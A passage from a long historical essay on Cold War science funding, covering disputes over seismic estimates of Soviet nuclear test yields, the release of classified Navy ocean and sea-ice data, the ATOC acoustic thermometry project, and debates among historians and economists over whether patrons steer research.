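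Even with a correction of 0.45, the estimated yields of the largest Soviet tests after 1976 averaged about 175 kilotons. Lynn Sykes, who had used WWSSN records to confirm how the sea floor moves, later reduced this excess. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, divided the main testing area near Semipalatinsk into three parts, because P-waves from each differed slightly in strength. He then combined the P-wave magnitudes with those of Lg waves, which travel long distances trapped in the Earth's crust. A Norwegian array partly funded by ARPA recorded many of the Lg waves from about 4,000 kilometres away.

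Sykes still estimated that five explosions between 1976 and mid-1988 were above the limit, at 157 to 170 kilotons. He judged them all consistent with Soviet compliance, but conceded that his method could not rule out a breach of 10% or less. The treaty allowed one or two slight, accidental breaches a year anyway. His estimates were also close to the yields Soviet scientists published in 1989 for two tests in 1972. They reported 165 and 140 kilotons, and his method gave 154 and 138.

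### The case for suspicion

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted the United States free to test larger bombs, avoided the Nevada problem in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) by comparing Soviet tests at the same site with one another. Such explosions send their waves through much the same rock, so the comparison needs no correction. Soviet tests after 1978 seemed about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years, so either the later ones were around 300 kilotons or the earlier ones had been below 75. The Foundation did not believe that the Soviet Union would have stayed at less than half the 150-kiloton limit for so long.

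The comparison was sound, but the Soviet Union probably did stay that far below the limit. The largest published magnitudes rose from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 later. Evernden and Marsh's formula, with their correction of 0.45, converts these to roughly 55 and 173 kilotons. Both countries had hurried to test their biggest new warheads before April 1976, so Soviet designers may have had little need for large explosions in the next few years. Sykes found no Soviet test between 120 and 400 kilotons, at any site, from late July 1973 until June 1979.

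Officials had other reasons for caution. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that seismic measurements from a distance were not accurate enough to verify the treaty. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that Soviet officials could lie about the yields of the explosions Americans would use to calibrate their formulas. An intelligence service watching for violations may also reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

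But the panel had chosen its correction to make low estimates unlikely. High estimates were therefore bound to occur even if the Soviet Union was obeying the treaty, so they were poor evidence of a violation. The government still repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations from the early 1980s, and continued to do so after revising the correction. In June 1988 a congressional committee asked the director of the arms control agency for his reasoning. He replied that the government called violations likely because it could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which treated uncertainty about Soviet behaviour as evidence of cheating.

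Livermore, the weapons laboratory where Edward Teller had once looked for ways to hide tests, had already found no evidence of Soviet cheating, and its director told Congress so in 1985. Livermore designed bombs and had strong reasons to want testing to continue, so its view deserves particular weight. The first Bush administration dropped the word "likely" in February 1990.

*Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, goes further and claims that officials knew the accusations were false when they first made them. It is hard to establish what each official believed, but the record shows that the government disregarded good studies from its own researchers for years.

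### The meaning of "a factor of two"

In the 1970s American experts described their yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. If the Soviet Union exploded many 150-kiloton bombs, that is, 95% of the measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 a Defense Department witness told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", really have been as large as 300. In fact, only about one 300-kiloton explosion in 40 would register at 150 or less, and about as many would register at 600 or more.

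Van der Vink and Paine conclude that no government could count on such luck. That is true of random errors, which differ from one test to the next, but an error in the correction would shift every yield estimate for the site in the same direction. If the Americans had subtracted too much, all Soviet explosions there would have looked too small, and Soviet scientists, who knew the real yields, might have noticed and taken advantage of it. So the officials were right that calibration mattered, though they misdescribed the statistics.

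The random errors were also smaller than officials admitted. If several independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the factor for Z of them together is

F = K^(1/√Z)

If each method has an uncertainty factor of K = 2, combining two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. The government did not formally combine its measurements and kept telling policymakers that the factor was two.

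President Reagan asked the Soviet Union to accept a different method of measuring yields, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But at around 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but gave the committee no technical evidence, even when asked.

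Van der Vink had directed that study, so his later article with Paine does not independently support it. At the time, he worked for IRIS, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted a complete test ban. But the article also quotes Frank Gaffney, an opponent of such a ban, who wrote in 1988, just after leaving a senior post at the Pentagon, that some officials regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues". The method works only when the testing country lets inspectors drill beside its bomb, so it cannot detect secret tests, and discussing it took time away from work on a complete ban. However, The New York Times reported strong differences among government experts over CORRTEX.

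In 1988 the two countries tried their methods at each other's test sites. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, just over the limit. According to the Soviet news agency, distant Soviet seismographs measured 140 kilotons. The difference was within CORRTEX's margin of error, so it did not show which method was better.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

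The best way to settle the size of the correction was to put seismometers near the Soviet test site. Rock that absorbs seismic waves leaving the site also absorbs waves arriving there, so an instrument could measure the effect using distant earthquakes, without waiting for a nuclear test. In 1979 the United States proposed a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union agreed. But the United States withdrew the equipment under the export controls that followed the invasion of Afghanistan.

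In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August and wanted the United States to do the same. Under the agreement, researchers from the University of California, San Diego, worked at three temporary stations around the Kazakh test site, the kind of access that American negotiators had sought since 1958.

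In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work with 12 stations. The White House rejected the plan, even though a Pentagon official complained to the Senate that year that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet yields. IRIS and the Survey still reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy in April 1988. It led to a plan for about 20 permanent stations in the Soviet Union and a similar number in the United States that would send records to the Soviets.

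### Dissent by scientists the military had funded

Sykes built much of his career at Lamont on data and instruments that the military had paid for. In 1974 he joined the American team that negotiated the threshold treaty. In the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, he recalls finding that just two people controlled nearly all the information on how to turn seismic measurements into Soviet yields, and that both seemed determined to prevent a complete test ban. In the 1980s he published his own estimates and testified at five or more congressional hearings. He took the argument to general readers in *Scientific American* in January 1987 with *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*.

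He kept his military funding despite his dissent. The Air Force paid for his 1991 study, reviewed it and approved it for public release, with a standard notice that the views were his own. The funding had therefore not made him agree with the Pentagon. Richards and Evernden also contradicted the government openly.

These men were unusually well placed to disagree. Sykes and Richards were professors at Columbia, and Evernden worked for a civilian agency. They could calculate Soviet yields from records that anyone could obtain, largely because Vela Uniform had made the WWSSN's data open. Members of Congress who doubted the administration wanted to hear from them. Sykes was a campaigner as well as a scientist, and says he sees no line between the two. Critics who distrusted his motives could still check his magnitudes using the same records.

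Scientists with security clearances had less freedom, because they could see the government's constants but could not discuss them in public. The Air Force's own panel of experts had recommended the low correction in 1977. Seismologists whose salaries depended on military contracts probably had more to lose than a Columbia professor did. Nobody can say how many scientists kept quiet, because they left few traces, unlike the public dissenters, who left testimony and articles.

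## Opening the secret data, 1990 to 2026

From 1990 the American armed forces released large amounts of data that they had kept secret during the Cold War. The releases offer a rough test of whether secrecy had held back research. If researchers made important discoveries as soon as they saw the records, it probably had.

### The sea floor from space

The Navy launched the satellite Geosat in 1985 to measure gravity over the oceans for missile guidance. Discover's *The Seafloor From Space* reports that the results substantially reduced a missile's margin of error.

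Gravity also gives away the shape of the sea floor. An undersea mountain attracts water, so the sea surface bulges above it. A typical volcano 2,000 metres high raises the surface by about two metres, according to Howard and Clark, in *Satellite Data Reveal New View of Ocean Floor*. Geosat measured the height of the water with radar, along tracks about five kilometres apart. For a regular series of bumps,

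Δg = g × slope

where g is normal gravity, Δg is the largest departure from it, and the slope is the steepest on the water's surface. A slope of one millimetre in a kilometre therefore means that gravity differs from normal by a millionth.

The Navy released the closely spaced measurements in stages. It began in 1990 with a ring of ocean around Antarctica, added everything south of 30 degrees south in 1992, and released the rest in July 1995. Scientists had asked for the data, and a task force that Al Gore had set up as a senator recommended the final release. By then the European satellite ERS-1 had made similar measurements. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the Navy released its data only after the European data were public.

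David Sandwell of Scripps and Walter Smith of NOAA combined both satellites' measurements with soundings from ships. The soundings supplied the broad changes in depth, and the satellites filled in features as small as about 24 kilometres from crest to crest. *Global sea floor topography from satellite altimetry and ship depth soundings* (Smith and Sandwell, 1997) gave the map's resolution as 1 to 12 kilometres. The finer figure presumably applies where ships had taken soundings. The map showed the Foundation Seamounts, a chain of volcanoes 1,600 kilometres long in the South Pacific, which earlier global maps had missed. Geosat had surveyed the area by 1986, but the Navy kept the data secret until 1992, hiding the chain for about six years.

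The release did less to change theory. *Bathymetry from Space* (Sandwell, Smith and colleagues, 2001) calls satellite measurements a "spectacular confirmation" of plate tectonics. The new data revealed many details that geologists still could not explain, such as rifts that lengthen by cutting into older sea floor. They also showed that sea floor formed at slow-spreading ridges is rough across whole ocean basins, as well as near the ridges. But researchers had already used unclassified Geosat tracks in 1989 to find that ridges change character abruptly where the two sides separate at about 80 millimetres a year.

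Geologists had accepted plate tectonics almost thirty years earlier on much sparser evidence, and the dense data gave them no reason to change their minds. This counts against the claim that secrecy delayed the theory by decades. The test is incomplete, though, because detailed sonar surveys show more than satellites can, and the Navy's largest collection of these surveys, which mainly covers the northern oceans, was still secret in 2001.

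Civilian funding also left gaps. Most soundings in remote oceans date from 1950 to 1967, when expeditions explored out of curiosity and navigated without satellites. Later expeditions had far better equipment, but their funding depended on reviewers who wanted them to test a particular hypothesis, so they tended to return to the same few places. As a result, some unsurveyed areas were about as large as Oklahoma. Sandwell and colleagues had a reason to stress the gaps, because they were arguing for a new satellite, but anyone could check the gaps against the ships' tracks.

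### Submarine records of Arctic ice

American submarines have recorded the ice above them with upward-pointing sonar since 1958. The sonar measures draft, the depth of the ice below the waterline, which is about 93% of the ice's total thickness. The National Science Foundation (1998) announced that the Navy had approved the release of records from the "Gore Box", a swath of ocean between Alaska and the North Pole.

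A year later Rothrock, Yu and Maykut (1999), in *Thinning of the Arctic sea-ice cover*, compared ice drafts measured on cruises from 1993 to 1997 with those from 1958 to 1976. The average at the end of summer had fallen from 3.1 metres to 1.8.

That comparison was open to doubt because the Navy had chosen the routes and dates for military reasons. Ice in the release area is about a metre thicker in late April than in late October, and nearly twice as thick near Ellesmere Island as near Alaska. A spring cruise in one decade and an autumn cruise in another could therefore create a trend or hide one. Rothrock, Percival and Wensnahan (2008), in *The decline in arctic sea-ice thickness*, separated these effects by fitting a formula to 2,203 measurements, each an average over about 50 kilometres of track:

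D = C + I + A + S + error

Here D is the draft, C is a constant, and I, A and S are the effects of the year, the season and the position. The measurements came from 34 cruises between 1975 and 2000, and the formula accounted for 79% of their variation. With the effects of season and position removed, the average draft fell by a third, from 3.42 metres in 1980 to 2.29 metres in 2000. This analysis left out the oldest records, which people had read off paper charts by hand, so it does not depend on the weakest data in the 1999 comparison.

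Secrecy did more harm to the study of sea ice than to the study of the sea floor. In 1990 researchers were already disputing whether data from the few cruises they could use showed real thinning or natural variation. One group wrote that only an analysis of all the American and British cruises might settle it. According to the later formula, the ice was then thinning at its fastest, by about 8 centimetres a year. The Navy already had much of the data, but the first broad comparison came nine years later, and the full analysis of the American cruises came eighteen years later. Researchers spent some of that time converting paper charts into numbers. The record would not have existed without the Navy's submarines.

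### Taking the ocean's temperature with sound

The end of the Cold War also gave oceanographers a chance to use the Navy's equipment for climate research. Walter Munk and his colleagues wanted to measure the warming of whole ocean basins. A thermometer in one place does this poorly because passing eddies change the temperature several hundred times as much as a year of global warming does. The travel time of sound sent across an ocean through the deep sound channel averages out the eddies, and it gets shorter as the water warms.

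The travel time over a distance L at speed c is t = L / c. If the speed rises by a small amount Δc, the travel time changes by

Δt ≈ −L Δc / c²

Sound speeds up by 4 to 5 metres a second for each degree. Munk, Spindel and colleagues (1994), in *The Heard Island Feasibility Test*, assumed that the water at the depth of the channel warms by 0.005°C a year, which raises the speed by about 0.0225 metres a second. Over 10,000 kilometres, with c at about 1,480 metres a second,

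Δt ≈ −(10,000,000 × 0.0225) / 1,480² ≈ −0.10 seconds

The whole journey takes nearly two hours, so the method requires good clocks and a signal that stays recognisable.

In January 1991 the researchers tried this with powerful Navy sound sources lowered from a ship near Heard Island in the southern Indian Ocean, while scientists from nine countries listened. The day before the official start, technicians tested the equipment for five minutes. Three and a half hours later, a colleague in Bermuda, some 18,000 kilometres away, asked whether the sound he was hearing was theirs.

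The ship had sailed without permits to disturb whales because the American fisheries service had told the organisers very late that they needed them. The permits arrived just in time. Biologists on a second ship saw no sign of distress, but sperm whales stopped clicking during the transmissions.

The next project was Acoustic Thermometry of Ocean Climate, or ATOC. In late 1992 it won $35 million from a Defense Department environmental programme that Senators Gore and Sam Nunn had promoted, according to Acoustics Today (2005). The plan was to put one sound source on the sea floor off California and another off Kauai, Hawaii, and listen with the Navy's SOSUS hydrophones.

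The Kauai site was about three miles offshore, near the calving and breeding grounds of humpback whales. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that the sources at full power were about as loud as a passing supertanker. The public, environmentalists and some scientists objected, and the fisheries service held hearings. The permits eventually gave whale researchers control of the sources, so the climate measurements had to fit around the whale research.

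The method worked, and the researchers could measure the travel time of sound over 3,000 to 5,000 kilometres to within 20 or 30 thousandths of a second. The University of Washington's *Acoustic Thermometry of Ocean Climate* converts this to a precision of about 0.006°C in average temperature, while *Acoustics Today* gives 0.01°C. But when the Kauai source's first permit ran out in 1999, renewing it took nearly three years and cost more than half a million dollars.

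The announcement of Naomi Oreskes's talk on ATOC, in the Niels Bohr Archive's *NBA History of Science Seminar*, describes an experiment that aspired to "definitive proof of global warming" until environmentalists stopped it. The opponents delayed ATOC and probably helped to prevent a global network, but its sound sources transmitted, with gaps, from 1995 to 2006. The measurements did not provide that proof; *A decade of acoustic thermometry in the North Pacific Ocean* found that the trends over those years were small compared with the changes from one year to the next.

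### What nobody had asked about whales

Declassification could do little to answer the question that mattered most to ATOC's opponents, how low-frequency sound affects marine mammals, because hardly any measurements existed when the dispute began. The National Research Council's *Low-Frequency Sound and Marine Mammals* (1994) found almost no quantitative information on the effects on whales and seals, and no data at all on the hearing sensitivity of baleen whales, the group that includes humpbacks and blue whales. The committee could not say whether loud low-frequency sound would gradually deafen a whole species or have no noticeable effect.

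The Navy's hydrophones had picked up whale calls for decades, but recordings of calls do not show how noise affects whales. Because research that never took place leaves no secret files, anyone who judges Cold War patronage by what later came out of the archives will find delays, as with the Arctic ice, but miss neglected questions like this one.

The Navy had a reason to study the matter well before 1994. It committed in the late 1980s to developing a low-frequency sonar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Active Military Sonar and Marine Mammals*, and baleen whales call mostly at low frequencies. But the law could delay such research. A biologist could get a research permit within a few months, while an oceanographer whose experiment might disturb whales could wait up to two years for approval. Yet commercial fishing crews had an exemption that let them kill marine mammals,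 and nobody regulated the noise of supertankers. The National Research Council thought these rules discouraged research that would have helped protect the animals.

The lack of research hurt the Navy's own oceanographers, who had no evidence to reassure the public. Oreskes argues that they also lacked credibility, because they had built their science on studying the ocean as a place to fight wars.

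Most of the new money came from the military too. The Office of Naval Research paid for the 1994 review and took over funding ATOC's whale studies from the Pentagon agency that had started them. The fisheries service, whose job was to protect whales, had supported very little research on noise, according to the National Academies' *Marine Mammals and Low-Frequency Sound*, a second review, published in 2000.

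The whale studies found only subtle effects. Humpbacks moved slightly further from the California source while it was on, and those off Hawaii stayed underwater a little longer. The project's scientists concluded that these changes would not harm the population. The second review's committee was more cautious. Where the studies had found no effect, it often could not tell whether there was none or the researchers had made too few observations. It was more confident about elephant seals, whose diving did not seem to change.

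The clearest harm came from mid-frequency sonar. On 15 and 16 March 2000, 17 whales and dolphins, most of them beaked whales, stranded in the Bahamas while Navy ships were using sonar nearby. The government's joint interim report of 2001, listed in NOAA's *Related Publications*, named the ships' mid-frequency sonar as the most plausible cause of the animals' injuries. Both National Academies reviews had considered only low-frequency sound. The public controversy had drawn attention to the neglected question of low-frequency sound, but not to the more urgent question of mid-frequency sonar.

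The Navy took part in the investigation that blamed its own sonar, so its involvement did not guarantee a finding in its favor. Its earlier influence came from the questions it had not funded anyone to study.

### Relevance and peer review in the 1990s

Funding for research on nuclear testing moved between agencies several times in the same years. In 1990 Congress took money from ARPA, the Pentagon agency that had funded Vela Uniform, and gave it to the Air Force for a university research programme. Seismologists peer-reviewed the proposals. ARPA and the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests then scored each proposal for relevance, and funding depended on both scores.

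This steering was done openly, and the National Research Council recorded the resulting priorities. Telling explosions from earthquakes and locating them had high priority, estimating magnitude moderate priority, and detection relatively low priority. The review gives no reason for this order. Perhaps the officials thought detection depended more on building stations than on new ideas, since ARPA was spending most of its remaining budget on a prototype data centre for a future treaty.

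The relevance test also helped the study of regional waves, which had once been underfunded. The programme paid for this work, which governments would need to police a complete test ban.

Unsteady budgets discouraged people more. From 1993 to 1996 the programme awarded about $3.3 million a year, but it had budget problems every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

### Monitoring the 1996 treaty

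The 1996 treaty banned all nuclear explosions and created the International Monitoring System, a network of more than 300 stations that detect vibrations in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive debris. The treaty is still not in force, but governments have built most of the network.

American funding for outside research fell just as the job became harder. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* (Jih, 2024) describes a 1994 agreement that moved responsibility for this research from the Defense Department to the Energy Department, on the understanding that Energy would continue to support universities and companies. Universities and companies shared about $12 million a year in 1995 and 1996. For 1997, Defense planned to provide $8.8 million, and Energy nevertheless cut its contribution from about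 $4.4 million to $0.4 million.

The government was still spending heavily on monitoring. The Energy Department budgeted $69.6 million for it in 1997, including $45.1 million for satellites and $11.6 million for seismic methods, ten times as much as for infrasound. The National Academies' *U.S. Research Infrastructure* warned that urgent, expensive engineering tended to displace basic research, and that the best researchers would move to other fields if funding kept fluctuating.

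The same panel wanted scientists to have open access to the network's data, partly because civilian users would help keep the network going. Tsunami warning centres now receive its seismic data, and in 2011 its filters tracked the worldwide spread of radioactive material from the Fukushima accident. In 2021 biologists reported that its hydrophones in the Indian Ocean had recorded the song of what may be an unknown population of pygmy blue whales.

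### Who pays in 2026

Several agencies now pay for American monitoring seismology. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, a major funder, announced awards in August 2024 of $50 million over five years to two groups that together include 27 universities (Boyce 2024, *UAF receives funding to enhance nuclear proliferation detection*). The money also covers work outside seismology, including ways to detect mining or a running reactor from a distance. Detection had low priority in the 1990s but is now a main aim. One of the project's scientists said its goal was "to push down our current detection limits". The State Department has a smaller programme, whose seismic research peaked between 2018 and 2021. The Geological Survey and the National Science Foundation support the global network that earthquake researchers use.

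Ocean science also has many funders. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Involvement in Ocean-Based Research and Development* (2026) describes multiple federal departments and agencies that conduct ocean research or support it elsewhere. The Navy is still one of them, and it owns *Alvin* and several of the largest ships that universities operate. But an oceanographer whose question does not interest the Navy can apply elsewhere for funding, which was much less true in 1960.

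Disputes over nuclear testing have moved to smaller explosions. On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a test on 22 June 2020 that broke the terms of the 1996 treaty, according to Princeton University. In the 1980s everyone agreed that the Soviet explosions had happened and argued about their size. Now governments can disagree about whether a nuclear explosion happened at all, and the evidence may come from a few stations close enough to record a weak signal. Princeton described the accusation in a notice for a talk by Paul Richards, who had criticised the US government's estimates of Soviet yields forty years earlier. The talk's subjects included what happens when policymakers reject a conclusion that technical experts firmly hold.

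## How historians and economists have tested whether patrons steer science, 1987 to 2026

The Navy's declassified files show where secrecy delayed research, but not what scientists would have studied if someone else had paid them. To investigate this, historians have compared laboratories, classrooms and countries, and economists have measured how scientists respond when money moves from one topic to another. The debate over whether patrons steer science began with physics, the only field that received more military and government money than the earth sciences in the early Cold War.

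### Forman and Kevles on physics

In 1987 the historian Paul Forman published an article on American physics between 1940 and 1960. Its main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. According to Forman's figures, which Kaiser (2020) summarises in a lecture, funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting on the eve of the Second World War. Military agencies supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954.

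"Military" here includes the Atomic Energy Commission, although it was officially civilian. The commission paid for most of the big particle accelerators, so the shares would be lower without it. The military share rose from 96% to 98% even though the new National Science Foundation was also making grants, because military funding grew faster.

In a passage that Doel quotes, Forman argued that military funding had caused physics to undergo "a qualitative change in its purpose and character", by which he meant that most physicists had enlisted in the search for better weapons. He also thought they had "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had".

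A share of 98% shows that physicists depended on the military, but not that the military chose their questions. The share would be the same whether the military dictated every project or let physicists work on whatever they liked.

Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in 1990 that "physics is what physicists do". He meant that physics has no natural path from which the military could have diverted it, and that every patron affects the science it pays for. In *Cold war and hot physics*, he found that physics flourished under defence patronage. Particle physics grew, as did fields with obvious military uses, such as microelectronics. But he also concluded that physics had become part of the country's national-security research "across a broad front", which is close to Forman's view. They disagreed more about whether to call this a distortion than about what had happened.

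John Krige, another historian, criticised both Forman and Kevles. He thought Forman had treated state patronage as if it were state control, and that Kevles, by stressing that all patrons influence science, had made it impossible to ask what was special about this one. Krige has a point about Kevles's slogan that physics is what physicists do. It would be true whoever paid for the research, so no evidence could count against it. But historians can test Kevles's claim that physics diversified by checking which branches grew and which shrank.

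Naomi Oreskes, writing about oceanography, thinks the whole debate overlooked ignorance. She argues that Navy funding created "important domains of knowledge" but also lasting "domains of ignorance". Her argument does not require an undistorted science for comparison, but it does require evidence that the gaps follow the patron's interests. A list of unstudied subjects is not enough, because no patron can pay for everything.

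### What would count against each of them

Some physicists with military contracts kept working on fundamental problems, which counts against Forman's argument. In quantum optics, a field close to his main example, Marlan Scully worked on military devices and also published extensively on the foundations of the subject, and each kind of work gave him ideas for the other.

The Atomic Energy Commission's accelerators also fit poorly with Forman's argument. In 1948 the commission's scientific advisers told it that physics needed only one machine of the largest type. The commission built two, to protect physicists' "morale". A 1951 memo proposed counting the nuclear physicists who were eager to use accelerators, dividing by five, and building that many machines. These officials apparently cared more about having physicists available for the next emergency than about what the physicists discovered.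 In 1950 the physicist Henry Smyth spoke of "stockpiling" scientific manpower like any other war commodity.

A comparison of classrooms suggests that a patron that wants a reserve of physicists can still change physics. In the 1930s, American students of quantum mechanics had to discuss what the theory meant, for example whether an observer plays a special role in a measurement. By the 1950s, examinations consisted mostly of standard calculations. If military patrons and employers wanted people who could calculate, this looks like the kind of change Forman described.

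Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, tested that explanation and found no correlation between how a department taught quantum mechanics and where its students got jobs. But class size did make a difference. In the mid-1950s, graduate courses that took the philosophical questions seriously had about 13 students on average and spent 13% of their material on interpretation. Courses that concentrated on calculation had about 39 students and spent less than 3% on it. The two groups' typical ranges of class size did not overlap. Larger classes make it harder to discuss paradoxes and mark essays.

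Foreign textbooks fit the same explanation. In Canada and Britain, both enrolment and textbooks followed a pattern similar to that in the United States. In western Europe, where there was little pressure from student numbers after the war, textbooks still had long philosophical sections, which American reviewers called "excessive". In 1972, after the American boom had ended, physicists at Stanford started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics".

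Kaiser accuses Forman of "dollar determinism" because Forman does not explain how money influences ideas. But the large classes were partly the government's doing, because it wanted more physicists. After the war, the number of doctorates in physics grew twice as fast as in all other fields combined. In the mid-1950s, a committee at Berkeley complained that a physicist working on the foundations of quantum field theory was not "carrying his fair share" of graduate students, because his research did not provide suitable thesis topics. Class size therefore shows one way that patronage could work without any official having an opinion about quantum mechanics, rather than replacing patronage as an explanation. It could be added to the six channels that Watkins and Ohnesorge found in oceanography.

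Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, cite a military-funded project that interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This is good evidence against the idea that patrons dictate results, but not against the idea that they steer research, since the military had still decided that the Soviet system was worth studying.

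Krige's view would be doubtful if the patron made no difference, for example if similar oceanographers pursued similar questions whether the Navy or the National Science Foundation funded them. Oreskes's view fails for any questions that both the Navy and other patrons neglected, such as those about the giant squid.

Ideally, a historian would compare scientists in the same field who had different patrons. Doel mentions M. King Hubbert, a leading geophysicist with no ties to the Pentagon, who helped direct research at the oil company Shell. Hubbert viewed the environment broadly, more as biologists and ecologists did than was usual among geophysicists with military support. But scientists choose their employers, so Hubbert might have thought the same way even if the Navy had funded him.

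Such comparisons are scarce partly because of how historians pick their subjects. Wolfe's *Defending Cold War Science* accepts that military funding had pervasive effects and came with conditions, but complains that historians who "follow the money" end up studying only what interested the military and the intelligence agencies. They therefore see little of the science that might serve as a comparison. Historians also have reasons to prefer some answers to others. Wolfe describes a meeting of historians at which an argument over the term "Cold War social science" turned out to be about blame, since some of the scientists were colleagues and mentors of people in the room.

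### Blue paint and white paint

When asked whether military money changed their plans, many scientists have said that they told sponsors what the sponsors wanted to hear, then did the research they had always intended to do. Issues in Science and Technology describes a running joke among military-funded scientists about "bluewashing" their proposals. Oceanographers talked of painting their projects blue, the Navy's colour. If they were right, the Navy was unknowingly paying for pure science.

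Oreskes thinks the oceanographers mostly worked on the Navy's problems and later described the work as pure curiosity, rather than passing off curiosity-driven research as naval work. Her main example is the submersible *Alvin*, whose first three years of naval missions are missing from most accounts of its history. She says these years were "expunged", but the reviewer in *Issues in Science and Technology* suspects that is an exaggeration. A writer listing *Alvin*'s scientific dives would have an innocent reason to leave out the naval ones.

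According to Watkins and Ohnesorge, Oreskes offers several explanations for the white paint. Some scientists may have deceived themselves, or wanted the public to trust them. Others shared the Navy's anti-communism and took its priorities for granted. This last group is the hardest for a historian to deal with, because a scientist who agrees with the patron feels no pressure and can honestly say that nobody interfered.

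An oceanographer who worked at Woods Hole in the early 1970s, and later managed grants at the Office of Naval Research, remembers finding one of the office's documents on the "military relevance" of his group's work. He says officials had made up everything in it so that they could fund the research, and had taken none of it from the group's proposals or conversations with the office. He is defending an office where he spent much of his career, but the story is plausible, especially after the Mansfield Amendment. If officials did this often, military language in the files is also unreliable evidence, and Oreskes relies heavily on the files.

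Scientists' behavior after military funding declined may be more informative than anything they wrote. If oceanographers had merely presented their work as militarily relevant, they should have carried on with the same research under civilian patrons. Science News reports that many of them, and the people they had trained, struggled to reorient their research as the Navy became less important. That supports Oreskes, but not conclusively, because losing a generous patron would cause trouble for any scientist.

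Disclosure is less able to protect science from its patrons if scientists' testimony is unreliable. Several philosophers have argued that a scientist's values can legitimately influence research if the scientist is open about them and they match the values of the people affected. Watkins and Ohnesorge object that this assumes scientists can report their values accurately, and that a dominant patron may change the reports as well as the research. Readers can still check a funder's name against a contract, but they cannot check a scientist's sincere belief that the funder made no difference. Disclosure statements in published papers also cannot cover projects that nobody proposed.

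### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Economists can avoid relying on testimony by observing what scientists do when offered money to change topic. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, usually lets researchers propose their own subjects, but it also sets money aside for particular subjects and invites applications. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls for applications to estimate how much it costs to move a scientist from one topic to another. He looked at how much each call offered, how similar it was to a scientist's previous work, and whether the scientist applied.

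The similarity between a scientist's existing work and a call's topic mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So the calls mainly attracted scientists who were already working on almost the same thing, and had little effect even on those whose work was closer to the topic than most.

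An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated the cost of the change. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a small difference in topic, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply that the usual amount was about $330,000. The American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* gives a much lower premium of about 65%, perhaps because it refers to a smaller change of direction. It also reports that many scientists returned to their main interests when the grant ended.

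A simplified version of the scientist's choice helps to show what these prices mean. Suppose a scientist applies for the targeted money only if

pA > c + V

where p is the chance of winning, A is the size of the award, c is the cost of switching topics, and V is what the scientist could expect to get by applying for an ordinary grant instead. As an illustration, take a 25% chance of winning, a switching cost of $100,000 and an expected $200,000 from the ordinary grant. The award has to exceed $300,000 / 0.25, or $1.2 million. If there is no ordinary grant, V is zero and an award of just over $400,000 is enough.

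The prices in Myers's study are probably higher than a dominant patron would have to pay, because medical researchers who ignored a targeted call could still ask the same agency to fund their own ideas. A deep-sea oceanographer who turned down the Navy in 1955 had few other sources of funding. However, the study may overstate the money's influence if the agency chose subjects that scientists were already moving towards.

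Steering of this kind is not necessarily wasteful. Myers compared grants for similar research by grouping applications by the institute that would fund them, the panel that reviewed them and the year. The 2018 version of his paper found that directed and undirected research had about the same costs and benefits. The published version is more favourable to directed research, because the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

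A patron can also avoid most of the switching cost by paying to train new scientists, who have not yet specialised. In 1953, according to Kaiser, three-quarters of the new physics PhDs supported by the Atomic Energy Commission took jobs with it, though some would no doubt have wanted such jobs anyway. Vela Uniform trained many young seismologists in the same way. Cold War patrons could therefore still have had considerable influence on their fields, but Myers's results suggest that it came less from persuading established scientists to switch topics than from deciding which kinds of scientist to train more of.

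### Evidence from industry and from budget cuts

More of the evidence on this question concerns corporate funding than military funding. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues published *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, a review of studies from any field on whether companies influence which questions scientists ask. Of the 36 studies they found, 19 compared patterns of funding and generally found that companies favoured research on things they could sell. The other 17 used companies' internal documents, which described how industries such as tobacco had promoted lines of research that supported their legal and political positions.

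This scoping review mapped the available evidence without combining it into a single estimate, so it gives no figure for how far a company can move a field. The funding comparisons mostly cannot show whether companies changed what scientists studied or funded scientists who were already studying those topics. The internal documents are better evidence of what companies intended, but outsiders tend to see such documents because of lawsuits, so the available ones probably show some of the worst cases.

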